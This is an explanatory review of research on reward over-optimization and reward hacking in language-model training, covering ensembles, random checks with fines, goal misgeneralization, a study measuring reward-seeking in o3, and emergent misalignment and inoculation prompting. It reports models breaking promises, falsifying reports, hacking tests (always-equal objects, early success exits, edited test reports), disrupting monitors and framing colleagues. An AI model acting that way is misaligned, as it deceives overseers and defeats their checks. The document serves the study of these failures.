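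Collecting more data is therefore one of the more reliable remedies, but it is expensive. Gao and colleagues and the *Nemotron-Cascade* team found that larger reward models also help.

### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. If only one model overrates a response, the others bring the combined score down. Both Wang, Du and colleagues and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cite experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimization.

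The benefit depends on how similar the models' errors are. Suppose each model's error has variance s² and any two models' errors have correlation c. The variance of the average error of k models is then

s² × (c + (1 − c) / k)

In the earlier example, the error variance was 0.5, and a proxy gain of 3 brought a true gain of 2. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the error variance to 0.1, and the same proxy gain would bring a true gain of 2.7. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 0.3 and the true gain 2.3. Even an unlimited number of such models would bring a true gain of only 2.4, because averaging cannot remove errors that the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with different pretraining runs often disagreed, which is why they make a better ensemble than models with the same pretraining.

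Wang, Du and colleagues trained Qwen policies on the lower of the Qwen and Llama reward models' scores. The capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.22, and the gold reward rose from 1.67 to 1.78. But when Gemma 4 judges compared the final responses with the starting policy's, these policies won only 61.4% of the time, while policies trained on the Qwen reward model alone won 66.6%. The policies trained on the lower score also wrote much longer responses, averaging 728 tokens instead of 424.

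Whether this ensemble helped therefore depends on which measure of quality one trusts. The researchers ran it with only two seeds, and win rates varied considerably between them. One possible explanation is that both reward models rewarded length, and taking the lower of two scores does not discourage a habit that raises both.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also pause training to collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. The new comparisons cover the kinds of response that training has made more common. The extremely long Pong rallies in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues came from runs without this step.

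The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning predicts how much this might help. A single round that moves the policy a distance d earns a gold reward of d × (α − β × log d). Suppose the developer divides the same distance into k equal rounds, and each begins with a new reward model that has the same α and β. Each round earns (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

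gold reward = d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k

The predicted benefit of retraining is therefore β × d × log k. With the earlier invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, the gold reward from a single round peaks at 1.4, when d is about 3.5. Covering the same distance in two rounds would add 0.97 to that reward, and four rounds would add 1.9.

This prediction can't hold for large k, because it implies that enough rounds could produce unlimited quality over a fixed distance. With many short rounds, it also relies on the original formula close to the starting point, where the formula is known to be wrong. Finally, it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, but comparisons get harder to judge as the responses improve.

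According to Wang, Du and colleagues, later experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) show that repeated rounds reduce over-optimization, but by less each time. The logarithm of k, the number of rounds, follows the same pattern, increasing as much from one round to two as from two to four.

### Random checks with fines

Instead of replacing the reward model, a developer can occasionally check its scores during training. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. Each response had a fixed probability of a check. Unchecked responses received the proxy reward, and checked ones received

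gold reward − fine × (rent above a tolerance)

The tolerance was the 90th percentile of rent among the starting policies' responses, and responses below it incurred no fine. The researchers compared three schemes in which the probability of a check times the fine always equalled 1. For example, a response with rent 0.5 above the tolerance would lose 25 points in 2% of cases under one scheme and 2.5 points in 20% of cases under another, an expected loss of 0.5 points either way. Gary Becker's classic economic model of crime predicts that both schemes would deter equally well.

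The gold reward was now partly a training score, so it was no longer an independent measure of quality. The researchers relied mainly on the Gemma judges instead, which compared each final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Training scheme | Share of responses checked | Win rate | Capture index | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 | 424 |
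| Rare checks, fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 | 479 |
| Occasional checks, fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 | 416 |
| Frequent checks, fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 | 504 |
| Occasional checks, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 | 423 |
| Targeted checks, fine of 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 | 470 |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 | 525 |
| Length penalty, no checks | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 | 152 |
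| Lower of two scores, no checks | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 | 728 |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. Across the three schemes with equal expected fines, each tenfold increase in the probability of a check raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came as the probability of a check rose from 2% to 5%.

Large penalties probably worked badly because they made training erratic. Without checks, the worst response scored at most 1.3 points below the average of the other responses to the same prompt. The largest gap was 7.5 points with frequent checks and 28.7 with rare checks and large penalties. In that last case, a few responses that happened to be checked and penalized could dominate an update, even if many unchecked responses had the same fault.

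More frequent checks also put more of the gold reward into training, which could improve the policy without any deterrence. To separate the two effects, the researchers checked 5% of responses without imposing fines. The win rate rose by only 1.4 points over no checks, compared with 4.3 points with fines. This suggests that most of the gain at 5% came from the fines. The researchers did not repeat the comparison at 20%, where the gold reward would have had more influence.

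The targeted checks covered every response that the Qwen reward model scored higher than the Llama reward model did by more than a set threshold. At first this was 5% of the policy's responses, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, and the share grew to 8.2%. Targeted checks gave the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but per thousand checks they improved it by nearly the same amount as random checks, about 0.3 percentage points.

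A policy can also learn to avoid triggering a fixed rule. Tax economists look for evasion by counting people whose reported income is just below a threshold. The researchers applied the same method to the gap between the two reward models' scores and found 3.7% more responses just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict. With random checks, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval (−0.2% to 7.6%) includes zero.

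The length penalty did worst, reaching a gold reward of 1.27, compared with 1.67 without the penalty. The researchers had used short trial runs to choose a penalty strength that kept responses near their original length of about 220 tokens, but by the end of full training, responses averaged only 152. For Qwen policies, longer responses had scored slightly higher under the gold reward, so penalizing all length removed useful content along with padding.

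Random checks may still be an inefficient way to use a better judge. Each run produced 307,200 responses, so checking 5% of them required about 15,000 gold scores. The researchers had trained the Qwen reward model on only 3,000 comparisons, and they did not test whether using a similar number of judgements to add more comparisons would have worked as well.

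## Why one reward can produce models that behave differently elsewhere

Training scores a model only on how it behaves in the training situations. Two policies that act identically in all of those situations earn the same reward, even if they would act very differently elsewhere. Which policy a training run produces depends on other factors, such as the starting model, the variety of the tasks and which rule the network learns more easily.

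### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

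*Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specified. Wang and colleagues list the term among near-synonyms for reward hacking, but the two have different causes. The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon because its score rewarded the wrong behavior. In CoinRun the score was correct, but during training the agent could earn it either by going to the coin or by going to the right.

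Both rules earn 10 in every training level. Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2% of levels, and an agent that always runs right hits it by accident in half of those levels. That agent averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9, while one that goes to the coin still gets 10. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing 2% of the levels was enough to make agents much better at finding the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues got a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. This remedy takes little effort, but the developer has to know which two goals to distinguish.

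It may also be wrong to call the learned rule a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.1% of randomized levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

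In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Following the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour must have come from how the network learns.

A model can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward during training. In one experiment, an agent received a reward for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest required a key. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

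### Whether reward becomes a goal

Getting reward is a goal that fits every training episode, but whether trained models come to pursue it is disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that they generally will not. It defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If someone presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing rubbish, picking it up and putting it away. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has had no such motive to strengthen. Seizing the button would also change the robot's habits, and a robot that aims to clear up rubbish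 has a reason to avoid that.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that earn a lot of reward without eventually producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose main goal is genetic fitness. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

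In 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to a family of algorithms that includes PPO, which many of the language-model experiments above used. The writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

In the essay, Turner did not analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already read about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen its reasoning about them from the first step. He also accepted that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-based thinking, because it would help with all of them, while a habit such as putting rubbish away helps with only one.

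Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) build on that second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Citing Carlsmith and others, they argue that working out what the grader wants is a reliable way to score highly under almost any reward. They also cite Carlsmith, among others, for the idea that a model might seek approval as a means to something else, such as stopping developers from modifying it.

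Mallen and Shlegeris take a related view, using their behavioural selection model to identify which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, sorts these patterns into three groups.

| Pattern | Aim | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Finds new ways to get what it seeks, possibly including manipulation |
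| Schemer | Influence in deployment, as a route to long-term power | Tries to weaken oversight or take control |
| Kludge | A collection of narrower aims, such as matching test cases and pleasing the user | Repeats familiar shortcuts but is unlikely to pursue very new strategies |

All three could behave identically during training, including hacking the reward whenever possible, so the frequent hacks by coding agents don't show which pattern is present. The follow-up adds that the model omits how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, which might matter more than selection.

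To tell these views apart, researchers need situations where the motives lead to different actions. Based on Turner's definition, they could offer a model a choice between reward and a completed task, but a capable model may recognize the choice as a test. The model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence either, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief.

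### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI-safety group, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. This is different from reward hacking, because a model can seek reward without hacking and can learn a particular hack without reasoning about graders.

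The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example. A user asked a late training version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The team selected this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

For the main measurement, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on about 9,200 invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies would have no example to imitate.

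The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

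The second party is necessary because a model may treat one preference as evidence of another. In early trials without it, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, so it began using comprehensions. A model might also adopt the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. If the model reads in the documents that users want the opposite, that assumption can't explain why it adopts the grader's preference.

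### The gap over one training run

The team applied this method to four versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They paired four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) in every combination and tried two style choices besides comprehensions. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

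On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early version to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, but they should have grown too if the later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

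The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two goals. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

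| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Being told that the grader rewarded task completion did not make the late version less honest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. It became far more honest when told that the grader rewarded honesty. One plausible explanation is that the late version already expected a grader to reward finished tasks. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

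### Checking the measure

To check that the gap reflects what a model is trained to follow, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the party each version was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model's preference for the grader.

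They also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI-safety group, had trained to hack coding rewards. Both had learned to edit their test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the increase suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

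Højmark and colleagues use this result both to validate the measure and to argue that training on hacks makes models more reward-seeking. The second conclusion assumes the measure works, so the result can't fully support both. Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5 offers some independent support.

### What the gap leaves open about motive

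A large gap could reflect several motives. The model might pursue approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification or gain influence later. The researchers' definition deliberately does not distinguish between these. The model might also treat the grader as the best judge of good code. One of the invented documents might encourage that belief, since it described graders that took comprehensions as a sign of expertise.

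The study doesn't settle Turner's claim either. In the style tests, the program could work whichever style the model chose, so the model never had to choose between reward and a finished task. The promise test came closer to forcing that choice. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version usually kept its promise, which meant leaving its task unfinished. But the researchers suspect that both sets of documents drew attention to honesty, which may partly explain why the model kept its promise. The results do show that a model's beliefs about a grader can outweigh what it has learned about its developers' wishes.

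The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and outsiders can't examine the saved versions of o3. The team revised its documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might also notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

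If a model is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty, more training on graded honesty may not help. It already earns the same full reward as a genuinely honest model, so the two cannot be distinguished by their training scores.

### From hacked tests to wider misconduct

Training on one kind of task can also change how a model behaves on very different ones, as the spread of ChatGPT's goblins suggested. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to hack coding tests leads to more serious misconduct.

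*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the fullest public replication, describes the design of the original Anthropic study. The Anthropic team first taught models about some hacks, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks from the company's production training that were vulnerable to those hacks. One hack created an object that counted as equal to anything, another ended the program with a success code before the tests ran, and a third changed the test report to show "passed".

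The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in six evaluations unrelated to passing tests. These included questions about the model's goals, a chance to disrupt a monitoring system and a chance to frame a colleague. Training had not rewarded any of this misbehavior. According to the replication, the documents alone had not increased misconduct in Anthropic's models, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused it.

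Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks and included an instruction not to use them, all four models still learned to use them for most of the KL weights tested. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards.

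| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct was in one evaluation, so calling these models broadly misaligned would be an exaggeration. The researchers also trained comparison models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. The 32B model clearly showed more misconduct than its comparison model. The increase was less certain for the 7B model's first run, because its comparison model had also become slightly worse. Unlike in Anthropic's study, the documents alone increased misconduct in two of the four models, so the reward may not explain all of the change.

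The replication used a stricter judge, because the original evaluations sometimes counted confused or evasive answers from smaller models as misconduct. This makes the rates hard to compare with Anthropic's. The training tasks and the models' earlier training also differed.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker effect, though they did not test them. With only three hacks available, a model could memorize each one without learning a general habit of exploiting graders. Open models may also associate hacking less strongly with wrongdoing, or have a weaker sense of their own character. On this account, misconduct spreads when a model goes from "I am doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

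A stronger KL penalty also had an unexpected effect in some runs, leading the model to write reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then hack anyway. These runs showed less misconduct in the evaluations, but the researchers warn that such reasoning may make misconduct harder to detect.

### The same hack, with permission

If the spread of misconduct depends on what hacking implies about the model, developers might limit it by changing the instructions without changing the reward. *Inoculation prompting* uses this idea. The training prompt requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove that instruction when they use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced wider misconduct in models trained on hackable tasks.

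*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same effect in another set of experiments. Misconduct rose when models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Other models earned reward through the same hacking and differed only in their prompts, which presented hacking as acceptable. These models scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never hacked.

The same study tried to produce the effect without a prompt, by training a model on documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning and in debates, and judged its own hacks more favourably, but this did not prevent wider misalignment. The grader gap also warrants caution because it relies on similar documents, and a model may repeat an implanted belief convincingly without acting on it in every setting.

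Golechha and colleagues tested six versions of the instructions on Olmo 7B, ranging from telling the model not to hack to asking it to hack. The model learned to hack under all six, and learned fastest when asked to. The wording had some effect on misconduct, but the pattern was less clear than in Anthropic's study.

Even when inoculation works in standard tests, it may hide misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained this way could still misbehave when a later prompt resembled the training prompt. Some harmless prompts, and some that meant the opposite of the training prompt, had the same effect. Mixing harmless examples into the training data, or training on them afterwards, could leave similar hidden triggers.

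One explanation is that the model learns to misbehave in a particular context, and removing the instruction removes most of that context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. The prompts that brought back the most misconduct put the model in an internal state closest to the one the original instruction produced. Developers might use this similarity to choose test prompts, since a standard evaluation may contain none of the triggers.
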